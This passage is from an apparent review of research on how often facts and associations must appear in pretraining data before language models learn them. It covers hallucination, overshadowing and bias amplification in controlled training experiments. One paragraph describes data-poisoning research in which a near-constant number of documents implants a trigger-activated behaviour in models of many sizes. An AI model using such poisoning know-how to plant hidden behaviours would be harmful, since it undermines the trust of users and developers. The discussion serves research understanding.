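Theory explains why models learn rare facts late or not at all, but it doesn't predict how many mentions a fact needs. Several teams have tried to measure this by counting how often a fact appears in a corpus and testing whether models trained on that corpus can state it. Nearly all of this work concerns plain facts, such as where a poet was born, rather than stereotypes.

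### Counting the documents behind a fact

A fact can be worded in too many ways to search for them all, so Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, searched for pairs of names. For the question "In what city was the poet Dante born?", they counted the documents that mention both Dante and Florence, assuming that such a document often states how the two are connected.

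They first ran an entity linker over five corpora, including C4 and Wikipedia. An entity linker is software that matches names in a text to entries in a database, so that "Dante" and "Alighieri" count as the same person. This took about three weeks on a machine with 128 processor cores, and it produced a list of documents for every entity. The team then ran the linker on questions and answers from two standard test sets, TriviaQA and Natural Questions. If several answers were acceptable, they used the most common entity among them. If the question named several entities, they used the one that appeared most often alongside the answer. The number of relevant documents is then the number that appear on both lists:

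relevant documents = |D(question entity) ∩ D(answer entity)|

To check the method of counting relevant documents, the researchers read one "relevant" document for each of 300 questions. Of these documents, 33% contained enough information to answer the question, and another 27% contained something useful. A count of 100 therefore means perhaps 33 documents that give the answer.

Accuracy rose steeply with the number of relevant documents in the pretraining data. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, answered about 25% of TriviaQA questions correctly when they had around ten relevant documents, and more than 55% when they had 10,000. People who could read the background text did best on the questions with the fewest relevant documents, so difficulty alone doesn't explain the model's lower accuracy on them.

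The number of mentions of Dante alone, or of Florence alone, also predicted accuracy overall, but not among questions whose two entities appeared together fewer than five times. This matters for groups because a corpus may mention a people thousands of times but a particular fact about them only twice.

To test whether the correlation was causal, Kandpal and colleagues also changed the training data. They trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters on C4, then trained a second one on C4 with some documents removed. To choose these documents, they grouped TriviaQA questions by number of relevant documents (1 to 10, 10 to 100 and so on), took 100 questions from each group and deleted every document relevant to any of them. This removed about 30% of the corpus. The second model did much worse than the first on questions that originally had many relevant documents. On questions that originally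 had few, both models did badly and the difference was small.

The second model also trained for 30% fewer steps, but that made it only slightly worse overall and probably doesn't explain the drop. The experiment is good evidence that the documents cause the knowledge. But it only compares training on all of a fact's documents with training on none, so it doesn't show how much ten more documents would help the model learn a fact that already has ten.

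### Would bigger models or more data help?

BLOOM models improved only slowly on rare facts as they got larger. On Natural Questions with fewer than 100 relevant documents, accuracy rose almost linearly with the logarithm of the number of parameters. Kandpal and colleagues extended this line and estimated that BLOOM would need more than 10¹⁸ parameters to match people or a strong system trained for the task. Elsewhere in the paper they give the example of 10¹⁵, which is a thousand times fewer but still about 5,700 times the size of the largest BLOOM model. The forecast is fragile because it extends so far beyond the data, and it assumes that nothing about models would change except their size.

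The researchers also didn't expect larger corpora to help much. When they ranked TriviaQA questions by the number of relevant documents in each corpus, the rankings were very similar, with correlations between 0.87 and 0.97. Another web corpus would therefore mostly add text about facts that are already well covered.

Mallen, Asai and colleagues (2022), in *When Not to Trust Language Models*, were even more pessimistic about how much larger models help. They wrote 14,000 questions, called PopQA, and measured each subject's popularity by its Wikipedia page's monthly views. On the 4,000 questions about the least popular subjects, a model with 6 billion parameters scored 15%, one with 20 billion scored 16% and a version of GPT-3 scored 19%. Larger models improved mostly on questions about popular subjects.

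The disagreement may partly come from how the two teams defined "rare". Page views are a stand-in for mentions, and a later study suggests that they are a poor one for obscure subjects. Mozafari, Piryani and Jatowt (2026), in *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models*, counted mentions of 2,000 people, places, organisations, artworks and products in the 7.4 trillion tokens used to train OLMo 3, an open model. Over the whole set, page views and mentions had an average rank correlation of 0.76. Among the 1,000 least mentioned entities, it was only 0.10. (Correlations tend to be lower within a narrow range, so some of this fall is to be expected.)

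### Retrieval

A model can answer a question about a fact it hasn't learned if retrieval software supplies the fact. The software searches a collection of documents for passages related to the question and adds them to the prompt. When Kandpal and colleagues gave models a Wikipedia passage that contained the answer, accuracy rose sharply, especially on rare facts. A realistic search, which supplied three paragraphs that might not contain the answer, also improved accuracy at every level of frequency, and most on rare facts. The search worked slightly less well for facts with few documents.

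Mallen and colleagues found that a 2.7-billion-parameter model with retrieval beat GPT-3 without retrieval on their 4,000 least popular questions. But on 10% of all the questions, GPT-3 answered correctly on its own and incorrectly when given a retrieved paragraph. The paragraph contained the correct answer in only 14% of these cases, compared with 42% overall. The team got its best accuracy, 46.5%, by using retrieved text only for less popular subjects.

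Retrieval can therefore make up for a model's weak memory, but not for missing or skewed sources. A search for the people who appear in 300 documents about a smuggling trial may well return some of those same documents.

### Images

Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) found a similar pattern in models that work with images, in *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*. They collected 4,029 concepts from 27 test sets and counted how often each one appeared in up to five collections of captioned images. A training example counted only if tagging software detected the concept in the image and the caption mentioned it. They then compared these counts with the performance of 34 models, some that classify or find images and others that generate them.

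Performance followed roughly the same rule throughout:

performance ≈ a + b × log₁₀(number of examples)

Each tenfold increase in examples adds the same amount, b, to the model's score. If b is 10 percentage points and a model scores 30% on a concept with 100 examples, it would need 1,000 examples to reach 40%, 10,000 to reach 50% and 100,000 to reach 60%. The "exponential data" in the title refers to this growth in the number of examples needed for each equal gain.

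The rule held in two checks. In the first, the team removed the 50 million training images most similar to the test images, in case common concepts did well only because the training data contained near-copies of the test images. Performance fell, but the relationship with frequency remained. In the second, the team tested models trained entirely on artificial images and captions, with a different mix of concepts, and found the same trend.

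They also built a test from 290 of the rarest concepts, such as the wormsnake and eggnog. Forty image classification models scored up to 20 points lower on it than on ImageNet, a standard test. Among the higher-capacity models, though, each extra point on ImageNet came with about 1.6 extra points on the rare concepts, so the gap narrowed as ImageNet scores rose.

### Exposures per fact

Counts from real corpora are always approximate, so some researchers add invented facts to the training data and control exactly how often each one appears. For *What the Loss Curve Misses*, Lu and Zhang (2026) wrote biographies of 20,000 imaginary people, each appearing between 1 and 256 times, and mixed them into a billion tokens of educational web pages. Their model, which had about 40 million parameters, rarely learned facts that appeared eight times or fewer. Recall rose from 20% to 80% between roughly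 10 and 100 exposures.

*Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* (2026) reports a slower rise in models with 360 million parameters. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions about invented facts increased quickly over the first 300 exposures and levelled off at around 1,000. The paper suggests that learning looks even slower in studies of real corpora because they count documents that name an entity without stating the fact. The 300 documents that Kandpal and colleagues read support this explanation, but it can't be the whole one. Even if only a third of the counted documents state the fact, BLOOM had over 3,000 that did for facts it got right little more than half the time.

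| Study | Model size | What counts as one exposure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kandpal and colleagues | 176 billion | A document that mentions both entities | 25% correct at 10, over 55% at 10,000 |
| *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* | 360 million | An appearance of an invented fact | Steep rise up to 300, level at about 1,000 |
| Lu and Zhang | About 40 million | A biography that states the fact | 20% to 80% recall between about 10 and 100 |
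| Gu and colleagues | 70 million | A biography that states the facts | Almost nothing after 3,000, when biographies were 20% of the data |

No single threshold fits these results. Lu and Zhang made recall fairly easy, because each biography stated a fact in one of five fixed wordings and the test repeated the start of one of them. Wording varies far more in real text. *From Data to Knowledge* (2025) argues that there may be no clear point at which a model has "learned" a fact, and instead measures how recall changes with the number of exposures.

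The number of exposures needed also depends on the training method. Lu and Zhang repeated their runs with simulated 4-bit arithmetic, which takes less compute but is less precise. The model needed 1.52 times as many exposures to reach the same recall, although its average loss on new web text was only about 2% higher. A developer who checked only the average loss would probably miss most of the damage to rare facts.

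Forgetting also makes rare facts harder to learn. Badhe and colleagues describe how later training on common material can overwrite the small changes that a rare fact makes to a model. If a fact has ten mentions in a single pass through the corpus, they are on average about a tenth of the training run apart. If it has a million, the model has almost no time to forget it between mentions. Lu and Zhang spread each fact's exposures over the whole run, so their curves include the effect of forgetting but don't measure it separately.

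### What newer models know

The best models no longer score as low as models did in 2022. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They measured separately whether a model has stored a fact and whether it can produce the fact when asked, which earlier tests had combined. To test storage, they gave the model the original passage up to the point where the answer appears. To test recall, they asked four questions without the passage. Two ran in the opposite direction, for example asking which band first played at a certain club instead of where the band first played. A model had to get all four right more than half the time.

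GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95% to 98% of the facts. They failed to recall about a quarter to a third when they answered immediately, but only 11% or 12% when they reasoned first.

Models still did worse on rare facts, mainly because they had trouble recalling facts they had stored. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 94.5% of facts from the least viewed fifth of pages and 99.5% of those from the most viewed fifth. Without reasoning, it could recall 63.3% of the rare facts it had stored, compared with 84.6% of the popular ones. Reasoning narrowed this gap from about 21 percentage points to 12.5. For small models, storage is still a major problem. The smallest Gemma 3 model tested, with one billion parameters, had failed to store 85% of the facts.

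Some of the wrong answers in earlier studies may therefore have concerned facts that the model had stored but couldn't retrieve. The forecast that models would need 10¹⁵ parameters or more also looks far too pessimistic for facts like these. But every fact in this test comes from Wikipedia, so even the "rare" ones are fairly prominent compared with a fact that appears on two obscure web pages. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) tests rarer facts, with 1,094 questions drawn from web content that is scarce in models' training data. It also tests whether a model can give several verified accounts of the same fact where sources differ. This would be a useful test for facts about small groups, whose history may survive in a few conflicting versions.

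### Frequency as a shortcut

Uneven counts can also affect a model's answers, even when both things in the question appear in its training data. In *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison*, Chan, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied questions such as "Between France and Brazil, which country is larger?" Brazil is about 15 times larger, but France is mentioned about three times as often in OLMo 2's pretraining corpus.

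Researchers trained models with 163 million parameters on web text with a small number of added sentences comparing countries. At many points in training, they fitted a statistical model to predict the language model's answers from three clues: which country had appeared more often so far, which came first in the question, and which was actually larger. They then removed each clue in turn to see how much worse the predictions became.

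At first, frequency best predicted the models' answers, and they tended to pick the country with the more frequent name. Then they tended to pick whichever country appeared in a certain position in the question. The countries' true areas explained the answers only later, and only if the data contained enough comparison sentences.

To test whether uneven frequencies caused the first phase, Chan and colleagues selected web text that mentioned all the countries about equally often. The phase became much weaker. When they also balanced the added sentences, it nearly disappeared (in their conference abstract, they say it disappears), and the models learned the correct answers soonest. This evidence is experimental, not just correlational, although they acknowledge that choosing different text also changes its subject matter.

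The OLMo 2 models, which have up to 32 billion parameters, went through the phases in the same order. At the earliest available checkpoint of the largest one, name frequency was the best predictor of the model's answers in 15 of 18 tasks, including eight of the nine that asked for the smaller item, where the more famous name is usually wrong. The two smallest OLMo 2 models never learned to compare the areas of countries. The small experimental models came to rely less on frequency, but late in training they still did better when the correct answer was the more common name.

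Mozafari and colleagues looked for a related effect in fully trained models. They repeatedly asked two OLMo 3 models which of two entities was more popular, and turned each model's answers into a ranking. For the 32-billion-parameter model, the ranking had a correlation of 0.80 with the number of times each entity was mentioned in the corpus, but only 0.31 among the least mentioned entities. They conclude that the models' judgements follow exposure more closely than they follow Wikipedia popularity. That may be right, but the reported correlations can't settle the question, because they compare the judgements with exposure and Wikipedia page views with exposure, but not the judgements with page views.

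### What a model says when it lacks a fact

A model that can't recall a rare fact usually responds anyway, often with a common answer of the right kind. Mallen and colleagues noticed, for example, that models asked about the colour of something often answered "red".

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Overshadowing Causes Amalgamated Hallucination in Large Language Models*, examined this kind of error in prompts that set two conditions, A and B. They say that A overshadows B when

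p(y | A, B) ≈ p(y | A)

Here y is the answer, so the formula means the model gives much the same answers whether or not the prompt includes B. When the team asked an early OLMo model for outstanding male nurses, its list included people from soccer and a woman. The corpus mentioned male nurses 5,124 times, but a more common combination appeared 112,177 times. A few examples like this can't show how often the error happens, so the team also ran controlled tests.

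They trained existing models further on invented facts, with a common type outnumbering a rare type by between 10 to 1 and 100 to 1. Their measure of error was

R = p(common answer | rare question) / p(common answer | common question)

R is the rate at which a model gives the common answer to rare questions, divided by the rate at which it gives that answer to common questions. If those rates are 45% and 90%, R is 50%. In a task about people's gender, R for Mistral 7B rose from 50.6% when common examples outnumbered rare ones 10 to 1 in the training data to 75.3% when the ratio was 100 to 1. The training data contained the correct answers to the rare questions, so missing information doesn't explain the errors.

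In a follow-up, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing*, trained models from scratch on artificial sequences and found that R rises with the logarithm of P, the ratio of common to rare examples:

R(P) = α log(P/P₀)

Here α and P₀ are constants. If the same law holds for ordinary text, doubling a corpus wouldn't reduce these errors as long as the ratio stayed the same. The team also reports that larger models make more of these errors, but the evidence in their first paper is uneven. At a ratio of 100 to 1, the smallest Pythia model they tested had a rate of 95.8% and the largest had 92.7%.

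Overshadowing is a form of majority substitution, and it describes which wrong answer a model is likely to give. The theorem of Kalai and Vempala addresses a different question, which is how many wrong answers to expect about arbitrary facts such as birthdays. In its simplest form, it holds for at least 99% of possible training sets:

hallucination rate ≥ M − C − 300F/H − 7/√n

M is the number of facts that appear exactly once, divided by the number of documents, n. C measures how far the model is from being calibrated, F is the number of true facts of this kind, and H is the number of plausible false ones.

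Suppose a corpus has a million documents, each of which says what somebody had for lunch, and 150,000 of these facts appear only once. M is then 15%. By a standard statistical result, the chance that the next such document will contain a new fact is also about 15%. A calibrated model should therefore produce unseen statements about 15% of the time. It has no way to tell which of them are true, and almost all the possible ones are false. If C is 2% and there are a million false statements for every true one, the bound is

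15% − 2% − 0.03% − 0.7% ≈ 12.3%

At least 12.3% of the lunches that the model describes will be invented.

The result depends on its assumptions, including that unseen statements are on average equally likely to be true. *Innovation* (2026) points out that a more general version of the bound places no limit on the rate once the corpus is large enough relative to the number of possible statements. The theorem also describes a base model that writes without a prompt. Post-training can bring the rate below the bound by making the model less calibrated, for instance by teaching it to say that it doesn't know.

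### From rare facts to rare groups

Together, the counts and the experiments are strong evidence that models learn subjects badly when those subjects rarely appear in the training data, and that they often fill the gaps with common patterns. Both problems should affect small groups. Mallen and colleagues note that models probably have less reliable knowledge of minority groups, and that earlier research found that models relied on stereotypes when a question left the answer uncertain. They infer that models will rely on stereotypes more for minorities than for others, but they didn't test this.

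Conversely, a model may ignore the word "male" in a question about male nurses. It will then describe nurses in general and leave out any stereotype specific to male nurses.

The learning curves suggest one way a stereotype could come to dominate what a model says about a group. Of the 500 documents about the imaginary people, 300 report on the smuggling trial. Suppose the other 200 cover a hundred different subjects, two documents each. For a model like Lu and Zhang's, 300 exposures would probably be more than enough to learn about the trial, but two would almost never be enough to learn anything else. The trial might then be the only specific thing the model had learned about these people. It could give a generic description when asked about their daily life, and it might mention smuggling nearly every time it was asked what they are known for, although the conditional share in the corpus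 is 60%.

This is a guess about how the curves would apply to a group. The frequency studies didn't test it, because they scored answers as right or wrong and did not compare a trait's share in the output with its share in the data.

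## Training experiments: what changes when the data are changed

Counting can show that a corpus links a people with smuggling and that a model trained on it does too, but not that the first link caused the second. If the corpus also describes this people's neighbours as smugglers, the model might have learned the link from those texts, and the 300 documents about the trial might have made no difference. Researchers can test this by deleting or rewriting the 300 documents, training the model again and checking whether the link weakens. If nothing else has changed, the documents must have caused any difference.

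It is hard to isolate the effect of one feature of the training text, because two corpora usually differ in subject, style and sources at once. *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (Yahia, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compares models trained on different mixtures, using 25 data recipes and ten random seeds, and this kind of comparison has that difficulty. Even the order of the documents may affect a model's biases. The cleanest method is to go back to a checkpoint, a copy of the model saved partway through training, and repeat the rest of the run with the same documents in the same order, except for the edited ones.

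*Rewriting History* (Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues, 2025) describes a procedure for these experiments. A researcher chooses test questions on which the model shows the behaviour being studied, finds the training documents that might explain it, and edits them before retraining. The causal effect is the resulting change in behaviour. It can be real even if the edited documents are only one of several causes and the behaviour weakens without disappearing.

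Kandpal and colleagues tested this for facts by deleting documents from the training data. Fewer experiments have tested associations with groups, and most of them use small models.

### A language with known probabilities

In ordinary text, nobody knows the true probability of a sentence, so it's difficult to tell whether a model has made a rare one too likely. LeBrun, Sordoni and O'Donnell (2022), in *Evaluating Distributional Distortion in Neural Language Modeling*, solved this problem by having models learn an artificial language. They trained a medium-sized GPT-2 on 1.5 million sentences from the web and treated its output as the language. They could calculate exactly how likely this generator was to produce any sentence, then compare that with the estimates of new models trained only on its output. Their measure of error for a sentence x was

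error(x) = log p_M(x) − log p_L(x)

Here p_L is the sentence's true probability in the artificial language and p_M is the new model's estimate. If the true probability is one in a billion and the model's estimate is one in ten billion, the error is −2.3.

The team trained several models on a million sentences and tested them on 500,000 new ones. The models underestimated the probability of most of the genuine sentences, and by more when the sentence was rarer. Some underestimation is unavoidable, because a standard result in information theory shows that the average error over genuine sentences is zero for a perfect model and negative for any other. The increase in error with rarity is more informative, although it may partly reflect length, since longer sentences tend to be rarer and accumulate more small errors.

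The medium-sized model's estimates for sentences in the training data became almost exactly right after about five passes, whether the sentences were rare or common, but its errors on new sentences remained. When the team instead trained models on 30 million different sentences, the errors shrank at first and then levelled off.

To find where the missing probability went, LeBrun and colleagues garbled genuine sentences step by step, making up to 30 random swaps, deletions, insertions and substitutions. The model gave far too much probability to heavily garbled sentences, though it was about right for lightly garbled ones. The missing probability did not go to common sentences.

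The models gave too little probability to rare but genuine sentences and too much to ill-formed ones. This is evidence against the idea that models inflate the probability of everything rare. LeBrun and colleagues conclude that the models spread probability too evenly over possible sequences of words.

However, a trait's conditional share can rise even when every sentence that expresses it loses probability. Suppose a model gives sentences linking our imaginary people with smuggling 80% of their true probability, because they resemble one another, but gives the more varied sentences about other subjects only 50%. The share for smuggling would then rise from 60% to 0.48/(0.48 + 0.20), or 71%. LeBrun and colleagues didn't sort sentences by group or trait, so we can't tell from their results whether this happens. They also acknowledge that their artificial language is probably less structured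 than a natural one.

### Setting the bias by hand

*A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification* (Hall, van der Maaten and colleagues, 2022) tested amplification directly, using images. The researchers randomly divided the categories in standard image datasets into a positive and a negative class, then created two artificial groups by inverting the colours of some images. Because inversion is unrelated to what an image shows, they could choose exactly how strongly group and class were correlated.

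They inverted a fraction 1/2 − ε of the positive images and 1/2 + ε of the negative ones. At ε = 0, inversion carries no information about the class. At ε = 0.3, 80% of the inverted images are negative, and at ε = 0.5 all of them are. Amplification is the difference between the model's labels and the true ones:

amplification = Pr(predicted class | group) − Pr(true class | group)

The team compared the share of each group's images that the model assigned to a class with the share that truly belonged to it. If 80% of inverted images are negative and the model labels 85% of them negative, it has amplified the bias for that group by 5 points. The team averaged these differences over both groups and both classes, choosing the signs so that a positive number means a stronger bias. The true labels came from a test set with the same bias as the training set.

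Models amplified the bias at intermediate values of ε. Amplification generally increased with the bias in the data until that bias was nearly complete, when there was little room left for it to grow. In other respects the results were less simple:

| What the team varied | What happened to amplification |
|---|---|
| Model size | Lowest at intermediate sizes, higher for the smallest and largest models |
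| Amount of training data | Low with very little data, higher with more, then falling again |
| Training time | Highest early on, then a gradual fall and a slight rise near the end |
| How easy the group is to recognise | Negative when the class was easier to see, positive when the group was much easier |

Hall and colleagues suggest that small and large models amplify the bias for different reasons. A small network has to rely on whatever is easy to detect, which here is inversion. A large network can detect both the object and the inversion, and the inversion makes its predictions more confident. With very little data, models may not learn the bias well enough to amplify it.

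The researchers tested their explanation for the early peak by swapping the roles of class and group. The models now had to classify images as inverted or not, and the object in the picture determined the group. Early in training, the models weakened the bias instead of amplifying it, because they learned the easy task first and could do it without using the group.

They then blended pairs of pictures, one showing the class and the other the group, and changed how visible each was. Models weakened the bias when the group picture was faint. Once the group picture was more visible than the class picture, amplification rose until the models strengthened the bias.

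This may matter for text, because a group's name is often easier to recognise than anything particular about the person described. A model could rely on the name early in training and learn to use the rest of the description later. That would fit the theorem on stereotypical predictors, but Hall and colleagues studied only image classifiers with two classes.

The early peak may be consistent with the theory of Subramonian and colleagues, which predicts almost no amplification after a short training run, because the two studies measure amplification differently. Hall and colleagues compare rates of labels, whereas Subramonian and colleagues measure the gap in error between groups. A model can label nearly every inverted image negative without changing the gap in overall error between inverted and ordinary images.

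Two features of the design limit its relevance to rare groups. There were as many inverted images as ordinary ones, so the experiment varied the strength of an association but not the size of a group. The models also always chose the more likely label, which can exaggerate an association even when the underlying probabilities are right. The results are strong evidence that training can amplify bias in classifiers and that the amount depends on choices such as model size, but they are weaker evidence about language models that sample their words.

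### Swapping pronouns

Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) released *Pythia*, a set of language models designed for experiments on training. The models range from 70 million to 12 billion parameters. They were trained on two versions of the corpus, and all models trained on the same version received the same text in the same order. The team also published 154 checkpoints for each model, so other researchers can restart training at almost any point.

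To test whether pronouns in the data cause gender bias, Biderman and colleagues repeated the last 7% of training (21 billion tokens) from a saved checkpoint, changing masculine pronouns in the text to feminine ones. They did this for models with 70 million, 410 million, 1.4 billion and 6.9 billion parameters. For the 1.4-billion-parameter model, they also repeated the last 21% of training this way.

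They used two tests of bias. In their version of WinoBias, the model is given a sentence about people in two occupations, such as a mover and a librarian, and chooses "him" or "her" to refer to one of them. A score of 100% means it always picks the stereotyped pronoun, and 50% means no preference. CrowS-Pairs uses pairs of nearly identical sentences, one more stereotyped than the other, and the score is the percentage of pairs in which the model assigns a higher probability to the more stereotyped sentence.

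On WinoBias, the change lowered the score at every size. The 6.9-billion-parameter model went from favouring stereotyped pronouns to favouring the opposite ones. On CrowS-Pairs, bias also fell at every size, most clearly in the larger models, which had been more biased. On another test, the models became only slightly worse at predicting the last word of a passage.

The original and retrained models had identical histories up to the checkpoint, so this is good evidence that pronouns in the training data affect both scores. It also suggests that a fairly small part of training can change an association a model has been learning for much longer. However, the team removed masculine pronouns from all the remaining text instead of balancing them by occupation. If WinoBias has equal numbers of stereotypically male and female jobs, a model that simply came to prefer "her" everywhere would move towards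 50% without learning anything new about movers or librarians. But that preference couldn't explain why the largest model's score fell below 50%.

The effect of model size also differs between the two tests, with larger models showing less stereotypical bias on WinoBias but more bias on CrowS-Pairs. Biderman and colleagues suggest that the WinoBias result occurs because larger models learn more complex relationships between occupations and pronouns, and they use a similar argument to explain the CrowS-Pairs result. The CrowS-Pairs scores fluctuated during training, and the researchers don't know whether this reflects real changes in bias or an unreliable test.

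In a later experiment, Nadkarni and colleagues changed pronouns only in documents that mention the professions being tested, which is closer to testing the association itself. In their studies of facts and gender bias, they find that current methods of finding relevant documents don't fully explain what a model has learned. A count of documents in which "nurse" and "she" appear together may therefore miss some of the text from which a model learns to connect them.

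Neither experiment measured amplification, because neither compared the strength of the association in the model with its strength in the corpus.

### Adding stereotyped sentences

A different approach is to add biased text in steps and measure how quickly the model changes. Kabir, Tahsin and Ananiadou (2025) tested two kinds of language model this way in *From n-gram to Attention*. An n-gram model predicts the next word by counting which words followed the same few words in its training data. A transformer, the design behind almost all current large models, learns patterns it can apply to phrases that were not in its training data.

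The team trained 81 n-gram models and 162 small transformers on about 1.5 million sentences from the 2018, 2020 and 2024 versions of Wikipedia. They had GPT-4o write 1,000 stereotyped sentences, then added none, a third or all of them to the training data. The full set made up only 0.07% of that data. The bias score again came from CrowS-Pairs, this time covering nine kinds of bias and written as a fraction, where 0.5 means no preference.

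The n-gram models' scores rose by only about 0.5% to 1%. The transformers' scores rose much more, except in a smaller set of runs with a larger, GPT-2-type design. The table compares the average scores of the two transformer designs, with the standard deviation across models in brackets.

| Stereotyped sentences added | Small transformers | Larger GPT-2-type models |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.433 (0.047) | 0.513 (0.033) |
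| A third | 0.483 (0.028) | 0.500 (0.031) |
| All 1,000 | 0.524 (0.039) | 0.491 (0.034) |

The contrast with n-grams makes sense because an n-gram model can use an added sentence only where the test repeats some of its exact wording, whereas a transformer can apply the same stereotype in new words. This ability to generalise could let a few mentions of a group affect many different answers.

The small transformers didn't clearly become more biased. When trained without stereotyped sentences, they preferred the less stereotyped sentence in most test pairs. With all 1,000 stereotyped sentences added, they preferred the more stereotyped one in most pairs, but their score was closer to the neutral 0.5 than before. The larger models' scores moved in the opposite direction by less than one standard deviation. Kabir and colleagues take this as a sign that extra capacity makes models more robust,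 but these larger models have only 12 to 14 million parameters, so the result is weak evidence about models thousands of times bigger.

The choice of Wikipedia version mattered at least as much. Without any added stereotypes, transformers with the standard attention mechanism scored 0.34 on average when trained on the 2018 text and 0.47 on the 2020 text. Three separate samples of the 2020 text gave similar scores, which suggests that the difference between versions was not just due to chance in which sentences were sampled.

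In a further control, the team combined the 1,000 stereotyped sentences with 1,000, 100,000 or 1.5 million ordinary ones. Scores stayed low in the smallest dataset, even though half of it was stereotyped, and rose above 0.5 only with much more text. The researchers conclude that a model must become reasonably good at language before it can show this kind of bias. The score therefore depends partly on general ability, so a higher score doesn't always mean that the data were more biased.

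Kabir and colleagues also describe stereotypes about sexual orientation as the most strongly "amplified", because models of every type scored highest on them. But this compares categories of bias with one another rather than models with their data, so Wikipedia itself might contain stronger stereotypes about sexual orientation than about nationality.

### How few examples are enough?

In *Language Models Get a Gender Makeover*, Thakur, Jain and colleagues (2023) tried to reduce gender bias in BERT, an older model that fills in missing words, with as few as ten examples. They used BERT itself to find the Wikipedia passages on which it was most biased, replaced gendered words with phrases such as "he or she", and trained the model further on the edited passages.

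On StereoSet, a test of how often a model prefers a stereotyped word, the gender score fell from 60.28 to 59.44 (50 is neutral). The CrowS-Pairs score fell from 57.25 to 54.58. With 100 examples, the StereoSet score fell to 58.04. The model also became somewhat worse at choosing meaningful words over meaningless ones. Its score on that part of StereoSet fell from 84.2 to 80.3 after ten examples.

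Each result is an average of three runs. In the comparison of ways to choose the ten examples, the standard deviation was about 0.7 points on StereoSet and 3.1 on CrowS-Pairs, so both falls are close in size to the variation between runs. Choosing passages at random gave a StereoSet score of 60.6, slightly above the untouched model's, and a CrowS-Pairs score of 56.6. The choice of passages may therefore matter, but three runs aren't enough to be confident.

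The phrase "ten examples" also understates the intervention. The ten passages contained about 190 gendered words in total, and the model was trained on them 30 times after its main training had finished. Ten sentences scattered through a pretraining corpus would have far less influence, because billions of others would come between and after them. The study is stronger evidence that concentrated tuning can change a finished model than that a few mentions can shape a model during pretraining.

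There is stronger evidence that small absolute numbers of documents can matter in pretraining. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) found that a near-constant number of documents can implant a behaviour in models of very different sizes. This does not establish that the same number of stereotyped documents would implant a stereotype in any model, however much other text it is trained on.

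An implanted behaviour differs from a natural stereotype because it depends on a trigger that appears nowhere else in the training data. The planted response follows the trigger 100% of the time, and adding billions of ordinary documents doesn't change this because none of them contains the trigger. The model can learn the response without making worse predictions about anything else.

A corpus usually contains other information about a group besides the stereotype. If a larger corpus adds 500 documents about our imaginary people, none of which mentions smuggling, the share of documents about them that do mention it falls from 60% to 30%. The model should then predict smuggling less often after the group's name, even though the number of stereotyped documents is the same.

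The comparison with a trigger fits rarer groups better. If every document that names a people describes them the same way, the name is statistically much like a trigger, and more text about other peoples won't weaken the link. The model may still draw on what it has learned about similar peoples, which it can't do with a meaningless trigger. Souly and colleagues also found that further training on ordinary text gradually weakened an implanted behaviour, but a stereotype may last longer if new documents keep repeating it.

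### Training a model on its own text

Future corpora will include text from earlier models, so a small distortion could grow from one generation to the next. Suppose a model learns its data perfectly but generates text at a temperature of 0.9, the next model learns from that text, and the process repeats. If two continuations start at 60% and 40%, the first would rise to 61% after one round and 67% after five. An association that starts at 5% against a single alternative would fall to 0.7% after five rounds.

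Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026), in *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, tested whether repeated training of this kind increases gender bias. They used Qwen2.5-0.5B, a model with half a billion parameters, and 27,752 short human-written biographies. The biographies covered 28 professions in equal numbers, but most professions had unequal numbers of men and women.

The team first trained the model on the human biographies. They then gave it the first 30 tokens of each biography, had it write the rest at a temperature of 0.9, and trained it on the result. They repeated this for five rounds, generating new text each time and discarding the old.

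They measured stereotype preference with the gender part of CrowS-Pairs. They also asked the model to choose a person's profession from two options, such as nurse and physician, and compared its accuracy for men and women. The accuracy gap is the root mean square of this difference across the 28 professions:

gap = √(average of (accuracy for men − accuracy for women)²)

As a control, they trained another copy of the model repeatedly on the human biographies alone. The table shows each further round of that control beside a round of training on generated text.

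| Stage | Stereotype preference, own text | Accuracy gap, own text | Accuracy gap, human text only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 55.6% | 10.3 | 10.3 |
| After human biographies | 57.8% | 13.2 | 13.2 |
| One further round | 61.3% | 15.8 | 12.6 |
| Two | 56.9% | 15.4 | 11.3 |
| Three | 57.2% | 15.9 | 12.4 |
| Four | 59.1% | 20.4 | 12.6 |
| Five | 55.6% | 19.4 | Not tested |

Stereotype preference rose after the first round of training on the model's own text, then fluctuated and ended at the original model's level. The reported percentages are consistent with a test of about 320 sentence pairs, so the rise from 57.8% to 61.3% amounts to about 11 pairs. The results include no measure of variation between runs and no stereotype preference figures for the human-text control. This score alone is therefore weak evidence that bias builds up.

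The accuracy gap is more convincing. It grew from 13.2 to 19.4 when the model trained on its own text, but stayed between 11 and 13 when the model trained on human text. More training on biographies can't by itself explain the difference.

A loss of general ability doesn't explain the wider gap well either. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, the score fell from 42.1% to 33.8% after four rounds of training on the model's own text, and to 34.6% after four further rounds on human text. The scores fell by similar amounts, but only the copy trained on the model's own text had a much wider gap. Proskurina and colleagues warn that developers could miss the growing bias because perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, kept improving. However, they measured perplexity on each round's training text, and a model's own writing is probably easy for it to predict.

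The gap widened unevenly across professions. After five rounds, the model recognised female nurses 43 points more often than male nurses, up from 9 points after training on the human biographies. It recognised male attorneys 49 points more often than female attorneys, up from 21. These two professions account for about two thirds of the increase in the squared gaps. For interior designers, the gap fell overall from 30 points in favour of women to 21, although it reached 49 in the fourth round.

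The nurse and attorney results look like amplification, but the team didn't report how many of the nurses in the generated biographies were women or how many of the attorneys were men. The biographies may have become more stereotyped with each round, or the model may have become worse at recognising people who don't fit the usual pattern, even if the proportions in the text hardly changed.

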